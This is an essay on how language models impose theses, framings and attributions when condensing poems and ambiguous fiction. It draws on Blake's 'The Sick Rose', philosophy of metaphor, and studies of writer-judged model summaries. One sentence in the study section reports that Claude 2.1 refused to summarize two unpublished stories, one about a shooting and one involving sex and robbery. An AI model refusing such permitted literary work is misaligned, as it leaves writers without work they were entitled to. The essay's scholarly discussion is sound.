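# How language models impose arguments when condensing figurative or deliberately ambiguous writing

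## What condensing a figurative or ambiguous text involves

Condensing a text means writing a shorter version that keeps its main content. Many people now ask language models for a summary or the key points of an article, story or poem. The task is fairly well defined for a news report, which already consists of statements that a shorter version can repeat. A poem, an allusive story or an essay that avoids a firm position may contain no thesis, but the condensed version can still present one. An *imposed argument* is a thesis, framing or attributed view that appears in a condensed version but that the source does not state or clearly support.

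### How a language model produces a summary

A language model continues text by estimating what is likely to come next, adding a word or part of a word, and repeating. The first stage of training, on a large collection of text, produces a *base model*, which continues whatever it receives and may follow a question with more questions. *Post-training* then turns the base model into an assistant, often by using people's preferences between answers. When a user pastes in a poem and asks for a summary, the model receives the request and the poem as one sequence and generates an answer to follow it. Some models reason at length first, but the summary is still new wording rather than a selection of sentences from the source. A request for "key points" also fixes the form in advance as a list of short statements, although a poem may not have any points to list.

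Foster, McGillivray and colleagues (2026), in *The LALA Benchmark*, gave seventeen models 236 questions about language written by linguists, philosophers and literary scholars, and scored the replies against the question writers' ideal answers. The two base models showed almost none of the skill being tested, while post-trained versions from the same families did much better. Part of that gap may come from the question format, because in earlier work that Foster and colleagues cite, models recognized grammatical distinctions more reliably than they answered explicit questions about them. Even the strongest post-trained models, on a panel that included Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, still had trouble with ambiguity and literary style. In one question, a speaker promises "a ton of backstory" and gets the reply "Drop the lore man." The reply can mean "tell me the backstory" or "leave it out",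 and a model had to give both readings for full credit. The models were analyzing language, not condensing texts, so the scores measure only a skill that condensing requires.

### Summary, paraphrase and interpretation

Writing teachers distinguish three tasks that are easy to confuse when someone asks for a summary. A paraphrase restates a passage in new words. Baruch College's *Guide to Reading a Poem* (2016) tells students to write what the poem says "without trying to interpret what it means". A summary keeps only the main points. Johnson County Community College Writing Center's *Summary, Response, and Paraphrase* says it should be accurate, complete and brief, and should leave out the writer's opinion. An interpretation is a claim about what the text means, and it needs an argument. In DuCharme's *Writing About Poetry*, a guide for Hamilton College students, interpretation comes last,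 after description, paraphrase and analysis, and must rest on the evidence from those steps.

George Mason University Writing Center's *Quotation, Paraphrase, Summary, and Analysis* uses "Jack and Jill" to show the difference between summary and analysis. In the sample summary, two children are fetching water when an accident happens. The sample analysis suggests that the rhyme might teach children to take care over their chores, a lesson that appears nowhere in the rhyme. The sample paraphrase also goes beyond the rhyme, though, by having the water come from a well and Jack trip "without warning". Such small additions are hard to avoid in any rewording, and philosophers disagree about whether a metaphor can be paraphrased at all.

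### Ambiguity, vagueness, figures and gaps

A text can leave something open in several ways, and a shorter version needs to treat each differently. Three of the examples below are adapted from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011). The line about Achilles comes from Umberto Eco's 1990 Tanner Lectures, *Interpretation and Overinterpretation*.

- Ambiguity is the presence of two or more distinct readings that the text supports. "She picked up the bat" may concern an animal or a piece of sports equipment.
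- Vagueness is a single meaning with unclear boundaries. "He is bald" has one sense, but no exact number of hairs settles every case.
- Figurative language is wording whose point is not its literal sense, such as metaphor, irony or symbol. "Achilles is a lion" credits Achilles with courage and ferocity.
- Plain lack of information leaves a detail out of a clear statement. "I am going to visit one of my sisters" does not identify the sister.

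A single word can be ambiguous, vague and unspecific. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, in discussing vagueness, that "child" is ambiguous between offspring of any age and young offspring. The second sense is vague because it has no clear upper age limit, and the word doesn't specify whether the child is a boy or a girl.

Naming the sister in a summary adds a fact that isn't in the text. Calling the bat an animal selects one reading of an ambiguous word, and that reading is correct if the rest of the story takes place in a cave. *Deliberate ambiguity* is ambiguity or vagueness that the writer left in place on purpose, and selecting one reading of it damages the summary. In *Romeo and Juliet*, the dying Mercutio tells his friends that tomorrow they will find him "a grave man". A version that gives only "serious", or only "buried", loses the joke. Fiction also has gaps that context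 cannot fill. The philosopher Roman Ingarden called them "spots of indeterminacy", a term that *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers* (2026) discusses alongside ambiguity in its account of what readers contribute to a literary work.

*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) describes what happens when a model gives a single interpretation of a term that has several legitimate ones. The paper classes this as a form of *interpretive closure*, which here means presenting one reading as settled when the evidence supports several. It focuses mainly on contested terms such as "hate speech", and because it is conceptual, it does not estimate how often models do this.

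### "The Sick Rose" in three condensations

In Blake's eight-line poem *The Sick Rose*, from *Songs of Experience* (1794), a speaker tells a rose that it is sick and blames an "invisible worm". Readers have never agreed on what the poem is about. A class handout, the University of Murcia's *Práctica 6. William Blake*, lists nine possible interpretations, including England and the Industrial Revolution, Eve and the serpent, and innocence and experience. 瀬名波 (1997), in *Autoeroticism and Blake*, quotes the critic Leopold Damrosch, who finds at least four ways to read the poem (naturalistic, psychosexual, sociopolitical and metaphysical) and thinks it is richer for a reader who uses them all. 瀬名波 nevertheless argues that the most consistent reading is that Blake is condemning a woman's solitary sexual pleasure. Banerjee (2016), in *'If she passes the flower of her age . . .'*, reads the poem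 as an attack on St Paul's teaching about sex.

The author, not a model, wrote the three condensations below as illustrations. Italics mark wording that adds to the poem or narrows it.

A bullet list that states a thesis:

- *Blake argues that sexual shame corrupts love.*
- The rose *represents innocence*, and the worm *represents repression*.
- Secret love *inevitably* destroys *the person who hides it*.
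- *The poem is a warning to young readers.*

A description of the poem's words and how they work:

> A speaker tells a rose that it is sick. An invisible worm that flies at night in a storm has *located* the rose's bed of "crimson joy", and his dark, secret love is destroying the rose's life. Words for pleasure appear near words for harm, and the last word is "destroy". The speaker doesn't explain the rose or the worm.

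A version that names several readings:

> A speaker tells a rose that a worm's secret love is destroying it. *Some readers see a flower in decay. Others see a sexual encounter, or innocence giving way to experience.* *The poem does not decide between them.*

The description is the most cautious of these, but it still narrows the poem at one point. Blake's worm has "found out" the rose's bed, which can mean that it located the bed or exposed a secret, and "located" keeps only the first sense. The version with several readings adds more material, but it attributes each reading to some reader, and anyone can check that such readers exist. Its last sentence is itself a critical judgment, which 瀬名波 would reject.

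### Four kinds of change

The bullet list contains four kinds of change, sometimes several in one line.

Condensing the text involves *choosing one reading*. "The rose represents innocence" matches an entry in the University of Murcia handout and is a respectable view, but the list doesn't show that the handout has eight other readings.

It *raises certainty*. Blake's speaker talks about one rose and one worm, but "inevitably" turns their story into a law about secret love. In an essay the same change is often smaller and harder to spot, as when "may" becomes "does". The Johnson County Community College Writing Center warns students against this by telling them not to exaggerate the source.

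It *adds a framing*, meaning a purpose, an audience or a moral. The poem mentions no young readers and gives no advice. People add framings too, even when they try to keep summary and comment apart. Crossref-it.info's study guide *The Sick Rose* has separate headings for synopsis and commentary, but under "Synopsis" it retells the poem plainly, then brings in shame and guilt about sexuality, and adds that many critics find the poem eludes definite interpretation.

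Finally, it *assigns a view* to the poet. In *The Intentional Fallacy*, Wimsatt and Beardsley (1954) held that readers should attribute a poem's thoughts and attitudes to its dramatic speaker, and to the author only "by an act of biographical inference". Writing "Blake argues" skips that inference. EBSCO's *Archetypal and Psychological Criticism in Poetry* contains an extreme example, written by people, in which a sample Freudian reading concludes that the poet's secret love is for his mother. The article presents this as one school's approach among several. Without that label, a critic's theory becomes a statement about William Blake. This is called *attribution drift*, in which a particular person's view is restated as plain fact or attributed to someone else.

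A case from teaching shows how the kinds combine. Gur-Arieh and colleagues cite a Khan Academy chatbot that, when asked about the green light in *The Great Gatsby*, replied that it "represents my yearning for the past" and a hope of reuniting with Daisy. They object that the reply treats an open symbol as settled. But the chatbot, having said "my", was evidently speaking as Gatsby, and a character may well have a single view of the light. A student who copied the answer into an essay as the meaning of the symbol would fix the symbol's meaning and also turn one character's view into a fact about the novel.

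Every summary omits things, but it imposes an argument only if it commits the source to more than the original text does. A summary of "The Sick Rose" that leaves out the storm is poorer but adds no claim to the poem. An omission can also impose a claim, as when cutting the word "perhaps" makes a statement more certain.

### What counts as evidence of an imposed argument

Interpretation is a normal part of reading, and a reader who asks a model about a poem may want some. Showing that a model imposed an argument therefore requires evidence that distinguishes an imposed argument from a permissible interpretation.

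Eco argued that a rule for recognizing bad interpretations can exist even if no rule picks out the best one. His rule, which he traced to Augustine, was to check a reading of one passage against the rest of the text and reject it if another passage challenged it. He also asked whether a simpler explanation would do. His main example was Gabriele Rossetti, who believed that Dante's *Divine Comedy* contained a hidden Masonic emblem, a rose with a cross inside it and a pelican below. By Eco's count, the word for rose occurs eleven times in the poem and the word for cross seventeen times, but never together, and Christian tradition already explains why a religious poem would contain both. He was more lenient with the critic Geoffrey Hartman, who heard the unwritten word "tears" behind "trees" in a Wordsworth poem about a dead girl. Eco thought the evidence was weak but that the reading fitted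 the rest of the poem.

Much of the bullet list would pass this test. Nothing in Blake's eight lines contradicts the idea that the rose represents innocence. "Inevitably" and "young readers" are weaker, because no word in the poem supports them. If a reading passes, the remaining objection is that the list presents it as the poem's content when the user asked only for a summary. Measures of faithfulness, the degree to which the source supports every claim in a summary, address part of this problem.

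What the user asks for therefore matters as much as the poem. Gur-Arieh and colleagues grant that models must often choose a single interpretation to be useful. A user who asks for one strong reading has no reason to complain about getting one. DuCharme quotes the editor M. H. Abrams as saying that a poem has no one right interpretation but does have one "more right than any of the others". On that view, a firm reading is acceptable in an essay that argues for it, but a bullet list seldom includes the argument.

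A thesis can also come from the user. In one question, Foster and colleagues quote a speech from *Othello* and ask how it demonstrates Othello's jealous suspicions of Desdemona. The ideal answer is that Othello has no suspicions yet. A model that finds jealousy in the speech has accepted a false premise, which is a different failure from inventing a thesis in response to a neutral request.

Evaluators also have to decide what counts as the source. Wimsatt and Beardsley distinguish internal evidence, which comes from the language of the poem and is open to everyone, from external evidence such as letters and journals. A claim about "The Sick Rose" that has no support in its eight printed lines may have some in Blake's draft or illustration. Banerjee notes that Blake's notebook version gives the worm's love as "her" rather than "his". Blake also engraved the poem on an illustrated plate, and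 瀬名波 faults other critics for ignoring the picture.

A famous poem brings a further difficulty because the model has probably seen both the poem and criticism of it in training. *Large Language Models and Book Summarization* (2026) compared summaries of 25 well-known books that GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5-Flash wrote either from the full text or from memory alone. The full-text summaries were better overall, but for several works, including *Hamlet* and the *Divine Comedy*, the summaries from memory were better in many of the comparisons. Both models are now old, and whole books differ from an eight-line lyric, but the finding shows that a model can summarize a famous work well without being given the text. If a model's summary of "The Sick Rose" mentions sexual repression, the idea may come from Blake's words or from a century of criticism, and a reader can't tell which from the summary alone.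 A new or unpublished poem whose author is available to question makes a cleaner test.

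## Whether a metaphor or an ambiguity can be paraphrased at all

If no paraphrase could state what a poem means, every summary of "The Sick Rose" would fail, and there would be little point in criticizing a model's in particular. Some literary critics came close to that view in the first half of the twentieth century, and philosophers have had similar debates about metaphor ever since.

### Brooks and Empson

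The American critic Cleanth Brooks gave the view its name in "The Heresy of Paraphrase", a chapter of his 1947 book *The Well Wrought Urn*. He compares the structure of a poem to that of a ballet, a piece of music or a play, and calls it "a pattern of resolved stresses". A play reaches its ending through conflict, and few people expect it to be reducible to a statement. Brooks thinks a lyric works the same way, and that its unity is the balance its conflicting attitudes reach.

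Cleanth Brooks argued that the "rational meaning" "So wore the night" and "Thus night passed" seem to share is only the lowest common denominator of two different meanings, in a passage reprinted in Shmoop's *Cleanth Brooks Quotes*. He added that a critic who explains a poem's structure through a paraphrase is explaining it by something outside the poem. According to the entry *heresy of paraphrase* in the Dutch Algemeen letterkundig lexicon (2012), he accepted that an interpretation can be a rough approximation, but no more, and held that even this requires the poem's own means, such as metaphor, symbol and irony, which a list of plain statements doesn't use.

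The English critic William Empson defended ambiguity in *Seven Types of Ambiguity* (1930). He used the word for any nuance that allows different reactions to the same words. His best-known example is Shakespeare's "Bare ruined choirs, where late the sweet birds sang", which describes leafless branches. Empson listed many ways in which the branches resemble the choir of a ruined monastery, including that both are places for singing and both are made of wood. He thought the line was rich because readers cannot tell which resemblance to keep most in mind. The summary "The trees are bare" is accurate but leaves out all of these resemblances.

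A reader can mistake a word's meaning with little effect on the poem. The philosopher Donald Davidson (1978), in *What Metaphors Mean*, recalls an example from one of Empson's later books. John Donne writes that the blood labors to beget "spirits". Modern readers take the word as a metaphor, but Donne meant it literally, as the thin and active part of the blood. Empson found it curious that the change "leaves the poetry unaffected".

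### Black and Davidson on metaphor

The philosopher Max Black (1962) thought that "Man is a wolf" makes a reader apply commonplace beliefs about wolves to people, so that some human features stand out and others recede. In a passage that Elisabeth Camp (2006) quotes at length in *Metaphor and That Certain ‘Je Ne Sais Quoi’*, he wrote that such a metaphor can be put into plain language up to a point. But a good reader of the original senses which implications matter most, while the paraphrase presents them all as having equal weight. It "inevitably says too much", Black wrote, and with the wrong emphasis. He insisted that the paraphrase loses insight and not just style. His complaint closely fits a bulleted summary, since bullets give every item the same weight.

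Davidson agreed that metaphors can't be paraphrased, but for a different reason. On his account, a metaphor means what its words literally mean and nothing more, so there is no second meaning to report. When a critic called Tolstoy "a great moralizing infant", people could see that this was literally false of an adult, which prompted them to look for a likeness.

Davidson gives several arguments that metaphors have no special content beyond the literal meaning of their words. If they did, a clever enough writer should be able to get as close to that content in plain prose as anyone could want, since plain prose exists to express content. Dead metaphors should also keep the meaning they had when they were alive. But "He was burned up" now means only that he was very angry, whereas people who heard it when it was fresh would have pictured fire or smoke. T. S. Eliot's "The Hippopotamus" alternates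 between describing the animal and the True Church, and readers compare the two even though no word in the poem has a hidden sense. Finally, a list of what a metaphor brings to mind has no natural end, and much of what people notice isn't a statement at all. A metaphor works like "a picture or a bump on the head", which can make someone appreciate a fact without expressing it.

If Davidson is right, critics often treat the thoughts a metaphor provokes as part of its meaning. "The rose represents innocence" would then be a mistake even where the thought is a good one, because the thought belongs to the reader. He still thinks paraphrase can help an inexperienced reader see what a skilled critic sees. A model's gloss could do the same if it were offered as help with the poem and not as the poem's content. Black (1979) replied that if Davidson was right, much writing on metaphor "might well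 be consigned to the flames", and that even a mistaken attack should make people look again at how metaphor works.

### Camp's reply

Camp thinks both men ask too much of a paraphrase. She thinks an adequate paraphrase states literally and explicitly what the speaker is claiming, and leaves out anything the speaker only insinuated or happened to make the hearer think of. When Romeo says "Juliet is the sun", he claims, among other things, that she is a model of beauty and goodness and is worthy of worship.

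Camp answers Black's complaints one at a time. She shows that a paraphrase can keep the metaphor's emphasis with a diagram of Romeo's claim, in which heavier boxes mark the more important properties and arrows show which follow from which. She accepts that a paraphrase is often more definite than the original, but says that literal speech has the same problem. In one of her examples, a speaker describes a woman who thinks she is living the glamorous Los Angeles life but is "just another aspiring waitress". Any restatement of that would also commit the speaker to more than the speaker meant. Black also complains that a paraphrase loses the metaphor's insight. Camp agrees that a metaphor can give someone a new way of thinking about a subject, but a way of thinking isn't a claim, so a paraphrase can omit it without failing.

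She allows one kind of exception, as when a speaker says that she was left standing on an icy mountain crag in thin, cold air when a man walked out. The feeling is specific, English has no word for it, and the hearer may never have felt it, so any plain version has to use the image of the crag again. Other philosophers concede less. Stotts, in *Demystifying metaphor*, argues that even the most open-ended metaphors have adequate literal paraphrases, while Hills (2008), in *Problems of Paraphrase*, makes the more modest claim that many metaphors can be paraphrased without betraying the spirit in which someone offered them.

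In *Showing, Telling and Seeing*, Camp (2008) argues against Davidson that poems can convey messages that can be stated, as well as ways of seeing. In her example, Walt Whitman compares his soul to a spider throwing out threads, and one thing he communicates is that he is lonely. Camp adds that such messages are far from all that the lines convey, and that she may not have worded them quite right.

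Camp's discussion of deniability matters more for allusive stories. A referee who writes only that a philosophy candidate "is punctual and has good handwriting" lets everyone infer that the candidate is a bad philosopher, but nobody can quote the referee as having said so. Parables allow the same deniability. In the parable of the sower, Jesus describes seed falling on different kinds of ground and never explains the comparison to the crowd. Camp suggests that this protected him from charges of heresy and made his hearers do some of the interpreting. A summary that reads "Jesus argues that some people are too distracted to receive God's message" gets the usual interpretation right, but it reports him as stating something he had taken care to leave unstated. Replacing "Jesus argues" with "the story implies" would avoid this.

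### The argument against summaries, premise by premise

The strong case against summarizing a poem runs as follows:

1. A poem's meaning depends on its form.
2. A summary changes the form.
3. So a summary cannot state the poem's meaning.

The first premise has good support if it means that some of the meaning depends on form. Stone and Lepore (2012), in *The Poetic Imagination*, describe a poem as an invitation to examine how its form relates to its meaning. Lepore goes further, proposing that poems are partly about their own wording, a view that Holt (2018), in *Collision. Lepore on the Question of Poetic Aboutness*, largely defends against criticism by the philosopher Peter Lamarque. If so, replacing the words would change part of the subject, but only part, because "The Sick Rose" is also about a rose and a worm, which other words can name. Even the two phrases about the night both mean,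 at least, that the night went by.

The second premise is nearly always true. A summary can reduce the change by quoting, as the descriptive version of "The Sick Rose" did with "crimson joy", or by reporting a feature of the form, such as the poem's last word.

The conclusion does not follow from these premises unless *all* of a poem's meaning depends on its exact form. If it did, no summary of a poem, including a student's or an editor's, would state any of its meaning. The sentence about the waitress suggests that the same would be true of summaries of much ordinary prose. There would also be no difference between good and bad summaries. As Camp points out, someone who reports that Juliet helps Romeo to mature, and leaves out her beauty, has misread him. That criticism makes sense only if another summary could be better.

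A weaker claim still holds: a summary of a figurative text gives part of what the text conveys, tends to flatten its emphasis, and often makes it more definite. Human summaries do this too. But this doesn't explain why a summary would add a warning to young readers, since the case against paraphrase is mostly about what is lost, not what is added. The exception is Black's remark about saying too much, which describes how an honest attempt to restate an open phrase can fix its meaning.

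Ambiguity is easier to handle than metaphor in one respect, because its readings are distinct and a summary can list them. Davidson gives the example of Shakespeare's Cressida, whom the Greek commanders greet with kisses. In the line "Our general doth salute you with a kiss", "general" refers both to Agamemnon and to everyone in general. Davidson treats the line as two sentences joined into one, so a summary can state both and lose only the joke. But a summary of a story that never settles whether its narrator saw a ghost can't join the readings with "and". It has to present them as alternatives or say that the story leaves the question open.

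### Whether the author decides which reading is right

Camp ties a paraphrase to what the speaker meant, which seems to make the speaker its natural judge, but Wimsatt and Beardsley rejected that role for poets. Their essay on intention, first published in 1946, called the author's intention "neither available nor desirable" as a standard for judging a work's success. They argued that a successful poem itself shows what the poet was trying to do, whereas if the poet failed, the evidence for his intention lies outside the poem and the intention never took effect in it. The quoted claim is about success, not meaning, although Wimsatt wrote some twenty years later that they had wanted it to cover interpretation as well.

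Donne writes that "Moving of th'earth brings harmes and feares", and a scholar who knew of his interest in astronomy took this as the earth's motion around the sun. Wimsatt and Beardsley thought the words fitted an earthquake better, because the event Donne describes does harm and is over by the time people reckon what it "did and meant", whereas the earth's orbit is smooth and never stops. They accepted that Donne could have written a stanza about astronomy, but they didn't think his reading habits could outweigh the words of this one. A language model trained on a lot of biography could make the same mistake.

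The essay had critics from the start. Ananda Coomaraswamy, responding to an earlier article by Wimsatt and Beardsley, held that artistic criticism asks whether an artist achieved his intention, and that whether the work was worth making is a moral question. They answered that by this test a skillful murder would count as an artistic success. Patterson (1990), in *Intention*, objects that they wanted judgment to be the critic's monopoly, at a time when English literature was becoming an academic profession. This objection concerns their motives and doesn't refute them, but it raises the question of who decides once the author no longer does. If a poem belongs to the public, as they said, professional critics don't own it either.

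Camp notes that someone who uses a rich metaphor may intend the hearer to help determine what it means. If asked which reading is right, that person could truthfully answer that they did not intend a single one.

Several studies ask writers to judge models' summaries of their own work. The writers' judgments deserve the most weight when a summary makes a claim about the writer. If a summary said "Blake argues that sexual shame corrupts love," Blake's denial would count heavily against it. He would be only one well-placed reader among others in judging "The poem links love with harm," because that claim is about the words. Summaries of essays are closer to claims about the writer. Wimsatt and Beardsley themselves distinguish poems from practical messages, which succeed only if the reader correctly infers the intention, and an essayist who has avoided taking a position generally wants readers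 to notice.

### Ambiguity collapse

The problems so far apply to human paraphrasers too, but in March 2026 Gur-Arieh and colleagues argued that models raise a further one. They object to *ambiguity collapse*, in which a model settles on one of several legitimate readings, because it bypasses the discussion and dispute through which people usually work out a meaning. The definition excludes terms that have one correct sense in context. In their clearest case, an American judge, Kevin Newsom, used ChatGPT to test whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping" in an insurance dispute. The model answered yes to some prompts and no to others, and gave a tidy explanation. A judge would normally compare the competing definitions and justify the choice in public.

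They sort the possible harms into three levels:

- Process harms affect what people do. They may stop weighing interpretations, fail to develop the skill of interpreting, or lose their say over contested words to the companies that build models. Examples include museum chatbots that explain artworks to visitors and a tutoring chatbot's answer about *The Great Gatsby*.
- Output harms affect what the user receives. Reasonable alternatives go missing, borderline cases end up in tidy categories, or the model's own values enter the answer while it looks neutral.
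- Ecosystem harms build up across many users. One reading may harden into the default, or every model may give the same one. Groups may come to use a word in different senses without noticing, or lose a vague slogan that had held them together. People may also grow less able to tolerate ambiguity.

Translation is the example closest to literature. If a model translates a deliberately ambiguous phrase into one with a single meaning, and later editions copy it, readers of the translation may never learn that the original had another meaning.

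People settle ambiguities all the time, and the paper gives three reasons for treating models differently. Models are cheap and always available, so any tendency they have operates on a huge scale. People are "perhaps" more likely to treat another person's answer as something to think about and a model's as final. And when institutions fix a meaning, they usually have named authors, recorded reasons and some way to appeal.

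For literature, scale is the most convincing of these. The second is a claim about readers' behavior that experiments could test. The third applies less well to literature than to the courtroom, because nobody can appeal against a study guide, and students relied on study guides long before chatbots. A named critic's reading does at least attract rival readings, though, as the many interpretations of "The Sick Rose" show.

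Because picking one meaning is often useful, Gur-Arieh and colleagues regard collapse as a concern only where it leads to one of the listed harms. Their paper is conceptual and does not measure how often collapse occurs. Agreement between models could not serve as a simple measure, because in their theory both agreement and disagreement can be signs of trouble. They cite work in which several models judged the same scenarios against Anthropic's written principles for its models, and disagreed about what counts as humanity's benefit in 85% of the scenarios. They take this to show that the principle has several defensible readings, and that unanimity might have been worse because it would have hidden them. A test for collapse therefore has to check whether each answer lets the user see that other readings exist.

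### Ambiguity as something to evaluate

*Computational Hermeneutics*, an April 2026 position paper by Kommers, Ahnert and colleagues, argues that meaning depends on context and that several valid interpretations can coexist and naturally conflict. Hermeneutics is the theory of interpretation. In its central idea, the hermeneutic circle, a reader uses one line to form a view of the whole poem, then returns to the line with that view and revises both. Current tests mostly treat ambiguity as noise, which makes sense when a system has to work out whether "light" refers to brightness or weight. But a poem loses much of its richness when all its ambiguities are resolved, so Kommers and colleagues want evaluators to ask how well a system works within ambiguity. They recommend tests that run over several exchanges, involve people, and take account of the cultural setting.

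They also suggest that models preserve ambiguity by design, because a model assigns probabilities to many possible next words instead of committing to one. This is compatible with ambiguity collapse, which concerns the text a user receives. A model may give some probability to a summary about innocence and some to one about sexual guilt, but a user who asks once sees only one summary.

Kommers and colleagues offer principles but no scoring method, and some of their comparisons overstate how much freedom a summary allows. They liken marking a model's cultural output right or wrong to asking whether *Anna Karenina* is a better novel than *Jane Eyre*. It is much easier to check whether "The Sick Rose" mentions young readers, which it does not. A fixed answer key can also reward ambiguity, as the one for "Drop the lore man" did, but only when experts can list the readings in advance. That is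 realistic for a short reply and much harder for an allusive story.

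## Writers judging model summaries and readings of their own work

Several teams have given models new or unpublished stories and poems, so that the models could not draw on published criticism, and then had their writers judge the results. Most teams asked for interpretations, but Subbiah, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked for summaries in *Reading Subtext*. Their study tested GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Llama 2, which are now several generations old, but it is probably still the closest thing to a count of the arguments models impose when they condense fiction.

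### Twenty-five unpublished stories

Subbiah and colleagues recruited nine writers through the mailing lists of graduate writing programs, posts on X and direct emails. Eight had a writing degree and seven had published before. Four submitted five stories each and the other five submitted one each, for a total of 25, none longer than 9,900 tokens (words or parts of words). To check that the stories were unfamiliar, the researchers measured their perplexity with a small Llama model. Perplexity is lower when the model can predict the wording better. The stories scored between 9.2 and 21.6, while the first chapter of *Pride and Prejudice*, which was in the model's training data, scored 1.3.

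In December 2023 and January 2024, the researchers asked each model for one summary of each story. GPT-4 and Claude could process a whole story at once, but Llama had to summarize longer stories in parts and then summarize those summaries. Claude refused to summarize two stories, one about a shooting and one involving sex and robbery.

The prompt asked for a chronological summary of about 400 words that introduced the characters and settings, and it told the model to "include some analysis of the story". The models were therefore right to offer interpretations. The study shows how often those interpretations had support, but not how often the models would add a theme that the user hadn't asked for. GPT-4 was also told to use only information from the passage, which is in some tension with a request for themes that a story may never state.

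Each writer scored the summaries of their own stories from 1 to 4 for coverage, faithfulness, coherence and analysis. The lowest score for analysis meant that the summary contained none, and the highest meant that it touched on some of the themes, feelings or interpretation that the writer had hoped to communicate. Seven of the nine writers also highlighted individual errors in a total of 69 summaries. One of the error labels was *unsupported analysis*, an interpretive statement for which the writer found no basis in the story.

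| | GPT-4 | Claude 2.1 | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries with top marks for faithfulness | 44% | 30% | 8% |
| Summaries with top marks for analysis | 56% | 43% | 20% |
| Passages of unsupported analysis | 18 | 16 | 70 |
| Faithfulness errors | 16 | 26 | 62 |
| Average rating, reliable narrators | 3.45 | 3.29 | 2.60 |
| Average rating, unreliable narrators | 3.28 | 2.89 | 2.45 |

The writers highlighted 104 passages of unsupported analysis and also 104 faithfulness errors. Llama produced 70 of the unsupported passages, or about three per summary, against fewer than one per summary for GPT-4 or Claude. Part of that gap may exist because Llama summarized the longer stories in parts and then combined the summaries, which can easily miss themes that connect the parts. GPT-4 made far fewer errors of both kinds than Llama, but its unsupported analysis was about as common as its mistakes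 about the plot and characters.

The writers rated a summary's faithfulness by whether it misrepresented details or made things up. A moral that the story doesn't support counted under analysis instead. A summary could get the top rating for faithfulness and still impose an argument, so GPT-4's 44% doesn't measure how many of its summaries were free of imposed arguments.

Some of the faithfulness errors that the writers identified were also errors of interpretation. In one story, "The cold settled into me" implies that the narrator dies on a mountain, but in the summary the narrator decides to stay at the summit. In another, the narrator's cheeks grow warm around a character called Arkady, but Claude misidentified the person who attracts the narrator. Subbiah and colleagues thought Claude had defaulted to a conventional heterosexual and monogamous reading. A third writer objected that a summary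 had turned a contemplative ending into a contented one and left out "any feeling of hesitancy or reflection". The summary resolved a mood that the writer had left unresolved, which is a small case of interpretive closure.

The writers also marked 64 passages as vague, meaning that the summary mentioned something important without being specific. One complained of "stock phrases or stand-ins". So a model can't satisfy writers like these just by making fewer definite claims.

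### Narrators who can't be trusted

An unreliable narrator's account differs from what the reader should conclude. *Classifying Unreliable Narrators with Large Language Models* (2025) separates three forms of unreliability. The clues range from a plain admission, such as a drunk narrator's remark that it is hard to remember, to resemblance to a stock character type. Ten of the 25 stories had an unreliable narrator. All three models got lower average ratings on those ten, but the gaps were 0.15 to 0.40 points on a four-point scale, and with so few stories they could be due to chance.

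In one story, a narrator who calls himself practical wants a "small, normal life". He meets a woman who loves traveling and decides that she is just like him. GPT-4 wrote that the two share a desire for a simple life. Nothing in the story suggests that she wants one, and the reader has reason to doubt that he does. GPT-4 presented a character's dubious opinion of someone else as fact, which is a case of attribution drift. The error is easy to miss because every element of the false statement comes from the story.

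### The summary in which the author "argues"

Subbiah and colleagues print four examples of the best analysis in the summaries, including Claude's account of a piece about mental illness. In Claude's words, the author "analyzes" the common metaphor of madness as an infestation in a house, then "argues" that the metaphor fails to capture how innate and inherited bipolar disorder is. The house and the illness are one structure, and she has always lived in its cracks.

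Those verbs resemble the one in "Blake argues that sexual shame corrupts love", but the researchers present the passage as a success. The piece may have been close to an essay, which would make "argues" accurate. Or it may have dramatized the idea through a speaker, and the writer may have been glad to see it stated plainly. In either case, a reader who counted every "the author argues" as an imposed argument would have counted this one, possibly against the wishes of the writer, who alone knew the purpose of the piece.

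GPT-4's account of a story about debt is another of the four. It describes a casino as a small model of the whole economic system and treats the main character's loss of her eyes as a symbol of what people will do to escape debt. These readings are as definite as "The rose represents innocence". A firm symbolic reading is acceptable if the story was built around the symbol, and here the author could confirm or deny it.

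Writers also welcomed readings they had never intended. One praised a summary for analysis "that even I—the writer—hadn't done". This fits Camp's point that someone who uses a rich metaphor may want the hearer to help determine its meaning. But it makes the scores harder to interpret, because some writers were evidently judging whether a reading fitted the story rather than whether they had meant it.

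Summaries with the top mark for analysis still had an average of 1.22 passages of unsupported analysis. The average was 1.50 for those with a mark of 3 and 2.33 for those with a mark of 2. Summaries with a mark of 1 had none because they offered no analysis. These averages pool the three models, so Llama may account for much of the 1.22. The scale also helps explain that figure, since a summary could get full marks if it included only some of the writer's themes and added others. Someone who recognizes a story's main theme in a summary therefore has little reason to trust the rest of the interpretation.

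### What an author can and cannot judge

Writers are good judges of some questions about their own stories, such as whether the narrator died on the mountain. They also work fast because they already know the stories. A writer took five to ten minutes to rate the summaries of one story, while the researchers needed 60 to 90 minutes to read a story and review its summaries. Automatic scores mostly correlated weakly with the writers' ratings, so they could not have replaced the writers.

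Authors are less likely to notice when a summary leaves out an alternative reading. If a story supports two readings and its author has only one in mind, a summary that presents that one as settled would get full marks. The scoring form had no question about missing readings, and its error labels had no category for making explicit what a story leaves open. *Is the Top Still Spinning?* (2025) lists that fault by name in a rewriting prompt. An author who had left an ending open on purpose could still object in the comments, as the writer who noted the missing hesitancy did.

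Each story also had only one judge. Three language-processing researchers sorted a sample of 60 faithfulness errors into types and agreed moderately well, but they didn't check the judgments of unsupported analysis. It is unknown whether another careful reader would have found support for some of the 104 passages. The writers knew that models had written the summaries, which could have made them harsher or, as Subbiah and colleagues suspect, more impressed that the models could do any analysis.

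The study had no summaries by people. After the paper won a journal's best paper award for 2025, Columbia University published an article about it, *Can AI Understand Literature?* (Young, 2026). In the article, Subbiah says that a trained literary analyst would produce consistently strong insights, whereas the best model is "essentially a coin flip". The coin-flip description applies to GPT-4 as it was in late 2023. Trained analysts may well be that consistent, but the experiment did not test this.

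### Eight English poems and a critic who didn't know

Ichien, Stamenković and Holyoak (2023), in *Large Language Model Displays Emergent Ability to Interpret Novel Literary Metaphors*, gave GPT-4 eight poems of 10 to 29 lines and asked it to "please give your interpretation of the poem". Six of the poems were unpublished, and the other two had appeared too recently to be in its training data. The poet and editor Koon Woon graded the interpretations without knowing that a model had written them. He had written three of the poems himself and judged those first. Holyoak had written three others, and Amanda Gorman and Jay Parini one each.

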